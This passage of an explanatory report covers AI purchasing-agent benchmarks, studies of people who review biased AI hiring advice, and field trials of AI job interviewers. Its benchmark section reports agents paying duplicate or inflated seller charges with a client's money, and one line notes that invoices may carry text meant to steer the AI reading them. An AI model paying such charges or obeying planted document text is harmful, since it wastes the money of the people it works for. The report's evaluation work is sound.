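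The benchmark tests purchasing agents that choose their own sellers and spend fractions of a cent at a time, whereas an accounts payable clerk usually handles an order that someone else has already placed. But both carry the risk of paying whatever a seller asks.

Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. The main cause was a duplicate payment in 55 runs, a payment above the listed price in 55, and a wrong final answer from the agent in 25. The other 40 involved problems such as expired quotes, bad data or incorrect expense reports.

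The table shows how many tasks six of the models completed. The tasks fall into three groups according to their main difficulty.

| Model | Calculation and accounting (of 27) | Staying within budget (of 27) | Dishonest sellers (of 26) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 27 | 26 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 79 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 27 | 25 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 27 | 7 | 58 |
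| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 | 23 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 2 | 36 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's results show why a firm should test agents with dishonest sellers. It completed 51 of the 54 tasks in the other two groups, so a firm that tested only those might have trusted it with money. But when sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Models from the same company can also behave differently, as Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests. Across all 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters.

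In one of these cases, both agents had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when a seller asked to be paid again for a company filing. Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010, and passed. Sonnet 5.5 therefore spent less of the client's money, but Chen and colleagues have good reason to count the duplicate payment as a failure, because an agent that pays whenever a seller asks twice will invite more such requests. If an agent paid the $11,400 pump invoice twice, it would cost the firm $11,400 unless the supplier refunded the second payment.

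Duplicates and inflated prices, the two most common failures, were the main cause of 63% of the failed runs. Accounts payable departments already use simple checks against both. They search for duplicates and match invoices with purchase orders, neither of which needs a language model. A firm that keeps these checks outside the agent's control could prevent many of the errors even with a weaker model. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment.

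Fixed checks also matter because an invoice or other document may contain text meant to steer the model that reads it.

Even the best results don't establish that an agent is safe to run unsupervised. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, but a model with a true error rate of 3.7% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. That rate is about five times the 0.75% at which a review broke even in the earlier invoice example. The tasks used simulated sellers, and each model attempted each task once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service the agents used to access the models.

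### Payments too small to review

If a review has to prevent more loss than it costs, very small payments are never worth reviewing one by one, because even a review that catches a wrong payment can't save more than the payment itself. In the Onit study, an experienced lawyer's review cost $4.27, which is 427 times the value of a one-cent purchase.

Firms can still control such payments, but they have to do it in bulk. If an agent makes 100,000 one-cent purchases a year and 10% are duplicates, the firm loses $100 a year. Reviewing every purchase would cost far more than that, but someone who spent an hour looking through the payment log could find which seller keeps charging twice. At $47 an hour, Onit's estimate for an experienced non-lawyer, that review would cost less than it saves if it stops the duplicates in the first half of the year. A spending cap and an automatic duplicate check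 would cost even less per payment.

Whether a more expensive model is worth using also depends on the amount at stake. In the payment tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per task and GPT-6 Luna $0.07, including both computing and purchases. The extra $1.36 is hard to justify for an agent that spends two cents, but if a mistake on an invoice would cost $2,000, it is worth paying if the stronger model lowers the chance of a mistake by just 0.07 percentage points. A firm that picks a cheap model to process large invoices therefore probably loses more to mistakes than it saves on the model.

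## Experiments on people who review AI hiring recommendations

Giving a person the final decision doesn't reliably correct an AI's hiring recommendations. In an experiment where their choices had no consequences, people who reviewed racially biased advice reproduced most of the bias in their choices. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Yet professionals whose pay depended on choosing well often overruled advice that was better than their own judgement. A firm therefore can't know which mistake its reviewers will make without testing them.

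### Racially biased advice about equally good applicants

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the US screen résumés with a simulated AI that sometimes preferred one race. The experiment covered eight well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, so an attentive participant had to pick both men of one race and one of the other.

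To make the four candidates comparable, the researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT, had 40 other people rate them, and used the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They signalled race through names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

Each participant did four scenarios, the first without AI. In the other three, a green tick or red cross showed whether the AI recommended each applicant. When its advice was neutral, the AI recommended one white and one non-white applicant. When it was severely biased, the AI recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other. When it was moderately biased, the AI favoured white applicants as often as three existing language models had when the researchers had them rank the résumés. The researchers also tested a version that favoured non-white applicants equally often.

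The table shows how often participants picked two white applicants rather than one.

| AI's advice | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

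The differences between no advice and neutral advice are small enough to be due to chance. With moderate bias, participants' choices closely matched the AI's. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white applicants 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Under severe bias, participants resisted a little, but about 90% still sided with the AI on well-paid jobs and about 85% on low-paid ones. The direction of the bias hardly mattered. For well-paid jobs, *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports 90.4% agreement when the AI favoured white applicants and 90.7% when it favoured non-white applicants.

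These results come from 1,526 of the original 2,300 scenarios. The researchers dropped 429 because the AI had recommended the groups at the wrong rates, and another 345 in which the participant picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. Some participants evidently weren't reading very carefully, even though they saw only five short résumés at a time.

### What the 90% figure means for real recruiters

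Because the four main applicants were equally good, following the AI was a harmless way to break a tie in any single scenario. The AI's preference does harm only when it decides thousands of ties. Participants could hardly have noticed a pattern, since each saw just one severely biased scenario and one moderately biased one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers can spread an AI's bias without noticing it. It doesn't show whether reviewers would advance a weak applicant over a strong one because the AI recommended it.

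The participants also had little reason to try hard. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, however well they chose, and nobody's job depended on the outcome. Participants most often reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing, although there was no detectable difference in how more experienced participants responded to the AI.

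Stakes and expertise seem to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all of the four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did work they normally do. So 90% is probably too high for a careful recruiter with a vacancy to fill, but it may not be for recruiters like those who told Surati and colleagues that they barely check the AI's choices.

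Participants' opinions of the advice were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. About half rated it as good, and about half called it moderately important to their decisions. Even those who rated it as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI strongly favoured non-white applicants. Among people who called the advice unimportant, severe bias changed choices by 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, and by 49 points when it went against them. The researchers suggest that stereotypical bias is easier to spot, which is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory. Recruiters who tell a manager that they don't rely on the AI may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

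### Does better AI make recruiters careless?

Dell'Acqua's earlier paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because the reviewer stops trying, and it includes a mathematical model of the problem. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application takes effort equivalent to 0.2 but always leads to the right decision. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.25, so it's worth the effort. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds only 0.15, so the recruiter accepts the advice without checking. The recruiter therefore gets every decision right with the weaker AI but only 85% right with the stronger one.

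To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters got no AI. The others got an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and the instructions told them which. Twelve of the 44 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the results cover the other 32.

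| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters decided correctly | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference may therefore be better explained by the weaker AI making people more attentive. The other measure of effort, the number of times they clicked to open parts of an application, didn't differ significantly.

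The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point advantage of the 75% AI could easily be due to chance. It approaches statistical significance only on a second measure, which also gives credit for being confident when right.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a bigger problem for the idea that firms might want worse AI. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applicants, and the drop in accuracy implies that roughly 18 of those changes were mistakes and 8 were corrections. The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong on 28% of applicants.

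Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and differed in other ways too, so nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the percentages or the wording. He is more optimistic about the result for time. More experienced recruiters did better with the 75% AI and worse with the near-perfect one, perhaps because they were more willing to trust their own judgment.

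A later and larger experiment also found that people overruled good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done a five-minute addition task. They earned more if a person they chose had done well. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored both.

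Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than participants without AI. They also followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the instructions included a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants favoured women when they worked without AI but favoured men when they used the generic AI.

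Ignoring much of an AI's advice thus doesn't protect against its bias. These professionals followed the AI too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, but its preference for men still affected their choices.

### Recruiters at a Danish job site

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), recruiters improved on the AI's gender balance. The study uses 27 months of records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen an AI-recommended list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from the recruiters. The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates hadn't stated it.

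The measure of balance is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 1% of the men and 0.8% of the women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted women and men at equal rates.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
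| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found in a later search of their own | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters chose whether to check the list for each vacancy, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed, so the study wasn't a randomised experiment. They checked the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695, and the two groups may have differed from the start. The AI's own top picks were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which could explain part of the small gap between 0.81 and 0.85. Random assignment would remove this doubt, as in *Better Together*, which randomised whether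 recruiters saw an AI interview report.

A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top picks and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the list. The recruiters did change the outcome, and the ratio rose at each step from the candidates they saw, to those they clicked on, to those they contacted.

A more balanced list isn't necessarily more accurate. The ratio compares contacts with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the vacancy, so a month with many openings for electricians would lower it even if every choice were fair. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. But candidates responded positively slightly more often when the contacted group was more balanced, so there is at least no sign that balance made the matches worse.

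Unlike Wilson's participants, the Danish recruiters could also search a whole database for a better candidate. A reviewer who sees only the AI's shortlist can't look beyond it.

### Three reasons to agree with the AI

A recruiter might accept 90% of an AI's recommendations for several reasons. The AI may be right more often than the recruiter, in which case accepting its advice is rational. The recruiter may be saving effort and accepting advice that a few minutes with the résumé would have shown to be wrong. Or the recruiter may read everything and still have no independent basis for disagreeing. An accounts payable clerk who doubts a bill for 12 pumps can ask the warehouse how many arrived, but a recruiter who doubts a score of 71 for one applicant and 74 for another often has no comparable source to check.

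The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't tell a firm which one it has. An experiment could separate them as follows:

1. Plant known errors in the AI's advice, and have similar recruiters judge the same applicants without it. If the unaided recruiters make the same mistakes, the reviewers have no independent basis for disagreeing.
2. If the unaided recruiters do better, raise the reward for correct decisions and record which documents reviewers open. If they open more and accept fewer of the planted errors, they had been saving effort.
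3. If the reward makes little difference, tell some reviewers that the AI is less accurate than they thought. If they then accept fewer errors, they had been trusting it.

None of the experiments here did all of this. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, and recruiters followed the better AI more often. They may have done so because they rationally trusted it more, or to save effort, since checking a better AI is useful less often. Every recruiter had the same bonus scheme, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Recruiters spent ten seconds longer with the weaker AI, which suggests that effort played some part.

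In their experiment, Wilson and colleagues made the applicants equally qualified, so participants had no merit-based reason to disagree with the AI's recommendations. Trust can't fully explain why participants followed the advice, since people who thought it was poor still followed it.

The remedy depends on why the recruiter follows the AI. More time or a bonus for accuracy may help a recruiter who has been saving effort, but won't help one who can't tell two résumés apart. That recruiter needs new information, such as a work sample. If the AI is more accurate than the recruiter, pressing the recruiter to disagree more often will add errors, as the formula for the error left after review implies.

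### Remedies that researchers have tested

Reminders and warnings have not worked well. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, studied people who selected staff with the help of an AI ranking. Those who looked up more information about the applicants chose better. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, didn't change how much the extra information helped. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, people who were warned about discrimination followed the biased AI no less than the fair one.

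Explanations may help more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made decisions fairer, but it tested parole decisions, where the evidence and the people judging it differ from those in hiring.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status. Employers already use similar tests in training. Participants who took the test first favoured Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs about 13% more. For Asian applicants, the change appeared in low-paid jobs, where participants favoured them about 13% less.

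The University of Washington news release overstates this result by summarising it as a 13% drop in bias. Job status and the order of the tasks interacted significantly, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The reported effect also combines scenarios with and without AI advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI. The test takes each recruiter five minutes, so a firm loses little by trying it, but these results don't justify relying on it as a safeguard.

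Changing the AI had a clearer effect than warning the reviewer. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from the model, the gender bias in participants' choices disappeared. A nationality bias remained because participants had preferences of their own. Removing the two attributes also lowered the hiring model's accuracy from 91% to 85% in the researchers' own tests.

Deliberately using a weaker AI, as Dell'Acqua suggests firms might sometimes do, seems like a poor choice. The extra ten seconds per application add up to about 39 minutes for a vacancy with 233 applicants. The resulting decisions are at best slightly more accurate than when people work with the better AI, and about ten points less accurate than if the better AI had decided alone. Dell'Acqua's other suggestion, an AI designed to keep people engaged, may be more promising, but the experiment didn't test one.

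A firm could also have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Dell'Acqua's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, a recruiter working alone is right 72% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree about 35% of applicants, and those disagreements would include 72% of the AI's mistakes. Where they agreed, only about 6% of decisions would be wrong, compared with 15% for the AI alone.

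The AI would be right in about 69% of the disagreements, so the recruiter's judgement shouldn't automatically override it. Someone would need to find out more about those applicants, perhaps through a short call. At 20 seconds each, the first judgements for 233 applicants would take about 78 minutes, and the 80 or so disagreements would take much longer to settle. The real benefit would also be smaller, because an applicant who is hard for the AI to judge is often hard for a person too.

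Recruiters would also learn more from their disagreements if they found out who was right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, and professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they got no such feedback. Employers can give reviewers feedback on the applicants they hire, and can also test reviewers on invented applicants for whom the right decision is already known.

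## Field experiments with AI interviewers

AI interviews led to more hires in one randomised trial with real applicants and to stronger finalists in another. But the AI mostly gathered information, and people usually chose among the candidates. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI can help recruiters decide, but much weaker evidence that it should make hiring decisions itself.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, replaced human interviewers with an AI voice for customer-service jobs. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, added AI interviews to the hiring of software developers. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in the Monash University working paper *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested recorded interviews and AI scoring for technology jobs.

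| Trial | What the AI did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service jobs | Held the interview | A recruiter held it |
| Developer jobs, first experiment | Interviewed applicants and wrote a report on their skills | Recruiters didn't see the report |
| Developer jobs, second experiment | Interviewed applicants, rated them and applied a pass mark | Résumé screening |
| Technology jobs, interview format | Nothing; applicants recorded answers to set questions | A live video call, or no interview |
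| Technology jobs, scoring | Scored the recorded answers | Professional evaluators scored them |

### Customer-service jobs in the Philippines

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the trial. Of these, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

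The AI and the recruiters worked from the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took language and analytical tests. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
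|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, AI interviews produced about ten more offers, ten more people who started work and eight more who were still there a month later. In a survey, 61% of PSG's own recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% had predicted lower retention.

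AI interviews led more people to start the job, but those who started were no more likely to stay for a month than those interviewed by humans. In both groups, 82% of those who started lasted a month (626 of 763 after human interviews, and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, says that among candidates who accepted an offer and started the job, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. But the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up.

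That is still a good result for the firm. After AI interviews, 68% of offers led to a start, compared with 65% after human interviews. If recruiters had just become more lenient, the extra hires should have been worse, and a smaller share of offers should have led to a start.

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a revised version of the paper, adds that the productivity of hired workers didn't decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei's (2026) review of research on AI in recruitment, points out that the productivity records cover only some of the workers, and that the workers covered vary by measure. The finding is reassuring but can't rule out a difference among the workers without records.

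PSG supplied the data and had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there as chief AI economist.

### Failed calls and the choice of interviewer

The AI had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, so about one in eight failed for reasons specific to AI interviewing. The comparison includes everyone assigned to the AI, so the gains already account for these failures. But an applicant whose call crashes could still be wrongly rejected unless the firm arranges another interview.

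Most applicants seemed comfortable with the AI. Of those who had a choice and made one, 78% picked it. Convenience probably explains a lot of this, because the AI could call at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The procedure may also have nudged people towards the AI, since it phoned applicants who hadn't yet chosen. In a follow-up survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, people rated AI and human interviews about equally overall. They found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination after AI interviews (3.3%) than after human ones (6.0%).

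Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100, on average, on the analytical test), so an employer could treat the choice as a clue about ability. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the trial's data to model what would follow, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their results. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better, and the firm hires more people, both suitable and unsuitable. If the employer secretly uses the choice, the firm and strong applicants gain while weaker applicants lose. If everyone knows that the choice counts, the firm and strong applicants still gain a little, and weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

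These are predictions from a model, and the difference in test scores is small. An employer that acted on this difference would penalise many good applicants who chose the AI only because it could call that evening.

### Why consistency may have helped

Jabarian and Henkel credit the gains to what they call "controlled variance". Suppose two applicants are equally willing to work night shifts, but only one of their interviewers asks about it. The recruiter who reviews the files will see a difference between the applicants that comes only from their interviewers. This is noise in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's sense, and it arises before anyone makes a judgement. An AI that asks every applicant about the same topics, and also follows up on individual answers, should remove some of it.

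The transcripts fit this account. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned summary of a January 2026 draft of the paper, reports that the AI also kept closer to the guide's wording and order. The correlation for topic order was 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for recruiters. The AI's interviews had more back-and-forth exchanges, a feature that predicted job offers in the recruiters' interviews.

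But the trial didn't randomise consistency itself, so other explanations are possible. Recruiters cut about a quarter of their interviews short because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. Only about 7% of the AI's interviews ended this way. These early endings must account for some of the difference in topics covered. Handing over the interview also meant that recruiters could no longer reject someone partway through a call, so some of the extra offers may have gone to people whom a recruiter would have cut off.

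*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the trial's registration, describes the experiment as varying who conducts the interview. The experiment also varied whether the interviewer evaluated the applicant. Recruiters judged the interviews they held themselves, whereas AI interviews went to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. A recruiter in that position might judge more fairly, or just more generously, whether a person or an AI had asked the questions. A further group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another evaluated, would have shown whether this was the case.

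Recruiters gave AI interviews higher scores but put less weight on those scores, which also doesn't quite fit the theory. If AI interviews were less noisy, recruiters should have relied on them more. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points after a human interview and by 7 points after an AI interview, when recruiters relied more on the language test. Perhaps they didn't trust an interview they hadn't held, even if it was better. Less noise is still a plausible reason for the gains, but the trial doesn't establish that it was the main one.

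### A developer job with 37,000 applicants

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with micro1, which sells an AI interviewer. Two of the four authors list micro1 as an affiliation. The AI interviews applicants for 30–40 minutes, sets a short coding task and gives recruiters a report that rates each skill.

In the larger experiment, an advertisement for a junior web-development job drew about 37,000 applications (34,493 in a later version of the paper). About 70% of applicants got an invitation to an AI interview, and the other 30% went through résumé screening. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the interview.

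To pass, an applicant needed at least two years' experience, a mid-level rating or better in soft skills and in each of three technical skills, and a good score on an automated check for cheating. Of the 5,560 people who completed the interview, 286 passed. Recruiters removed those they thought had cheated and picked 35 finalists from the rest. In the other group, recruiters picked 35 finalists using résumés and a keyword-based score.

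The hiring manager who interviewed the finalists didn't know which group they came from. After AI interviews, 54% (19 people) passed, compared with 34% (12 people) after résumé screening. The standard error of this 20-point gap is 11.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 43 points. One version of the paper marks the gap as significant at the 5% level, but that standard error doesn't support this on the usual two-sided test. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, which is significant on the same test.

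The smaller experiment isolates the effect of the report better, because all 1,108 applicants had already completed the AI interview and random assignment determined only whether recruiters saw the report. The recruiters therefore had similar applicants to choose from and differed only in what they knew about them. When recruiters saw the report, 46% of their finalists passed the blind interview, compared with 29% when they did not. The plausible range for the difference is again wide, from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

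The reports seem to have helped partly by exposing exaggerated résumés. In the larger experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements. A keyword score would have counted these skills in the applicant's favour because it credits any skill listed.

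AI interviews also changed which applicants ranked highest. Aka and colleagues ranked applicants once by AI interview and once by résumé score. The third who rose most in the AI ranking had an average of 2.7 years of experience, and the third who fell most had 5.6. For a junior job, this shift toward less experienced applicants may well be an improvement. An employer using the same system to hire senior staff should check that it isn't rejecting people with useful experience.

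### How much the developer trial delegated

The pass mark eliminated about 95% of the people who completed the AI interview, and recruiters chose all the finalists from the rest. The AI's output therefore determined most rejections, which brought this trial closer than the others to delegating rejection to the AI.

The study provides little evidence about whether those rejections were right, because nobody who failed got a final interview. The researchers looked up some applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Of those who passed the AI interview, 23% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who failed and 16% of those who never completed it. Completing the interview may therefore indicate that someone wants a job more reliably than passing it indicates that they can get one.

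Finalists from the AI group did much better, at 41%. The researchers take this as a sign that recruiters used the reports well. But many of those finalists had received offers for the advertised job. If the LinkedIn count includes that job, the 41% partly reflects who passed the final interview.

### Recorded interviews and AI scoring

Firms often switch from live to recorded interviews and introduce AI scoring at the same time. The Monash trial separates the effects of these two changes. The switch to recorded interviews drove applicants away, but AI scoring seems to have improved the assessment of those who stayed.

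Avery and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the US and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 applicants to record answers to five set questions and 94 to answer the same questions live on Zoom. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live call and 40% of those asked to record themselves. The live call is a fairer comparison for the recorded interview than the control group, where applicants only had to click a link, but the live-call group was small. Applicants with résumé scores in the top quarter also dropped out, with 70% completing the live call and 40% the recording. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but there was no such gap in the control group.

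Telling applicants in the invitation that AI rather than people would evaluate their recorded interviews had little effect on completion. The rate was about three points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video rather than audio lowered completion by six points. In a separate survey experiment, people shown an invitation to a recorded interview thought the process less fair than a live call and guessed that the employer had invited more competitors.

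The researchers then had a commercial AI tool and four professional evaluators score the 1,019 completed interviews. A year later, they checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles for new jobs, moves out of unemployment and seniority. The AI's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the evaluators' scores did. The AI also rated women and underrepresented minorities higher than the evaluators did, so a shortlist based on its scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women. A firm that adopted both changes would lose some women at the recording stage and shortlist a larger share of those who remained.

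This is the most direct evidence here about AI's judgement, as opposed to its interviewing. An important strength is that the researchers could follow applicants with low scores as well as high ones, which an employer normally can't do. But getting a new job within a year depends on what other employers think and how hard someone is looking, and seniority partly reflects the career a person already had. The AI also read only transcripts, while the evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, so some of its advantage could come from not seeing faces or hearing accents. If so, evaluators who read transcripts might do better too.

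Consistency explains only part of the AI's advantage. When all four evaluators scored the same 100 candidates, their scores had a correlation of 0.66. If their disagreements were random, a standard correction for unreliable measurements implies that removing them would make human scores better predictors by a factor of at most

**1 ÷ √0.66 ≈ 1.23**

That is well short of double. The evaluators probably also shared habits that made their scores less informative without making them disagree. Avery and colleagues found that the evaluators tended to let the first answer influence their scores for the rest, and to bunch their ratings together.

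### Whether AI hires better

Most of these trials did not test whether AI hires better than people. In the Philippines, recruiters decided on every offer. In the developer experiments, the alternative to an AI interview was usually no interview at all before the final round. The résumé score was also a weak comparison, since 1,400 applicants tied for the top mark. A recruiter who spent 35 minutes with each applicant might have learned as much as the AI did, but 5,560 such interviews would take over 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The AI's clearest advantage is that it makes interviewing thousands of people affordable, though applicants still have to spend those 3,200 hours and nearly all of them get nothing in return.

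The benefit also depends on the kind of job. PSG's clients need staff continuously, so its recruiters can make an offer to anyone who meets a quality standard. Better interviews can therefore lead to 12% more offers. An employer with one vacancy will make one hire either way, and gains only if it hires a better person than it otherwise would have. For such employers, the equal retention among people who started work may be more relevant than the rise in offers. Jabarian says in the Chicago Booth article that today's voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

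Aka and colleagues likewise treat their results as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve, because résumés are least informative for junior applicants. In micro1's past records, adding the AI report raised the AUROC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

AI interviews don't always save time or money. Among successful applicants in PSG's remote process, AI interviews took place sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to reach a decision, compared with 2.6 days after human interviews. The whole process took 22 days with AI interviews and 19 with human ones. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at local wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. At the lowest price, a firm needs about 8,500 interviews to recover a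 $10,000 set-up cost, while at the highest it never recovers the cost because each AI interview is more expensive than a human one.

### What a trial of delegated rejection would need

To find out whether AI can safely reject applicants by itself, an employer would have to let some of the rejected ones through, and could choose them at random, as Sarah Bana advises. The hiring manager would need to see them mixed in with the candidates the AI had passed, without knowing which were which.

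Suppose micro1 had sent 100 randomly chosen applicants who failed the AI interview to the final round, and 10 had passed. That would suggest that about 530 of the 5,274 people who failed were good enough to pass the final round, more than the 286 who met the pass mark. The estimate would be rough, with a plausible range of about 260 to 930, but it would still be evidence of a serious problem. Nobody has run this test, perhaps because it would require more final interviews than the 70 in the actual experiment.

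The employer would need to do the same for applicants whom recruiters had rejected. Recruiters also turn down suitable people, and without that comparison, the employer could blame the AI for a high rate of wrong rejections that is due to the job or the applicants.

An interview pass is also only an opinion about how someone will perform. In a better trial, the employer would hire the people who passed, regardless of the AI's assessment, and compare their work after six months or a year. The trial would have to include people who never finish the AI interview, since they made up about three-quarters of those invited in the developer trial. The employer could offer a random share of them a phone call with a recruiter instead.

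An accounts payable department can run the equivalent test far more cheaply by having a clerk recheck a random sample of the invoices that the software rejected.

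## Records of systems in use

Without running a trial, researchers can search the records of software in everyday use for problems that only show up across thousands of decisions. In the largest study of hiring records, one vendor's software recommended Black and Asian applicants much less often than others for some jobs, although its overall figures looked fair. There is less published evidence on bookkeeping and invoices. Companies report how much work the software does without people, but seldom how often it is wrong.

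### Four million applications, one vendor

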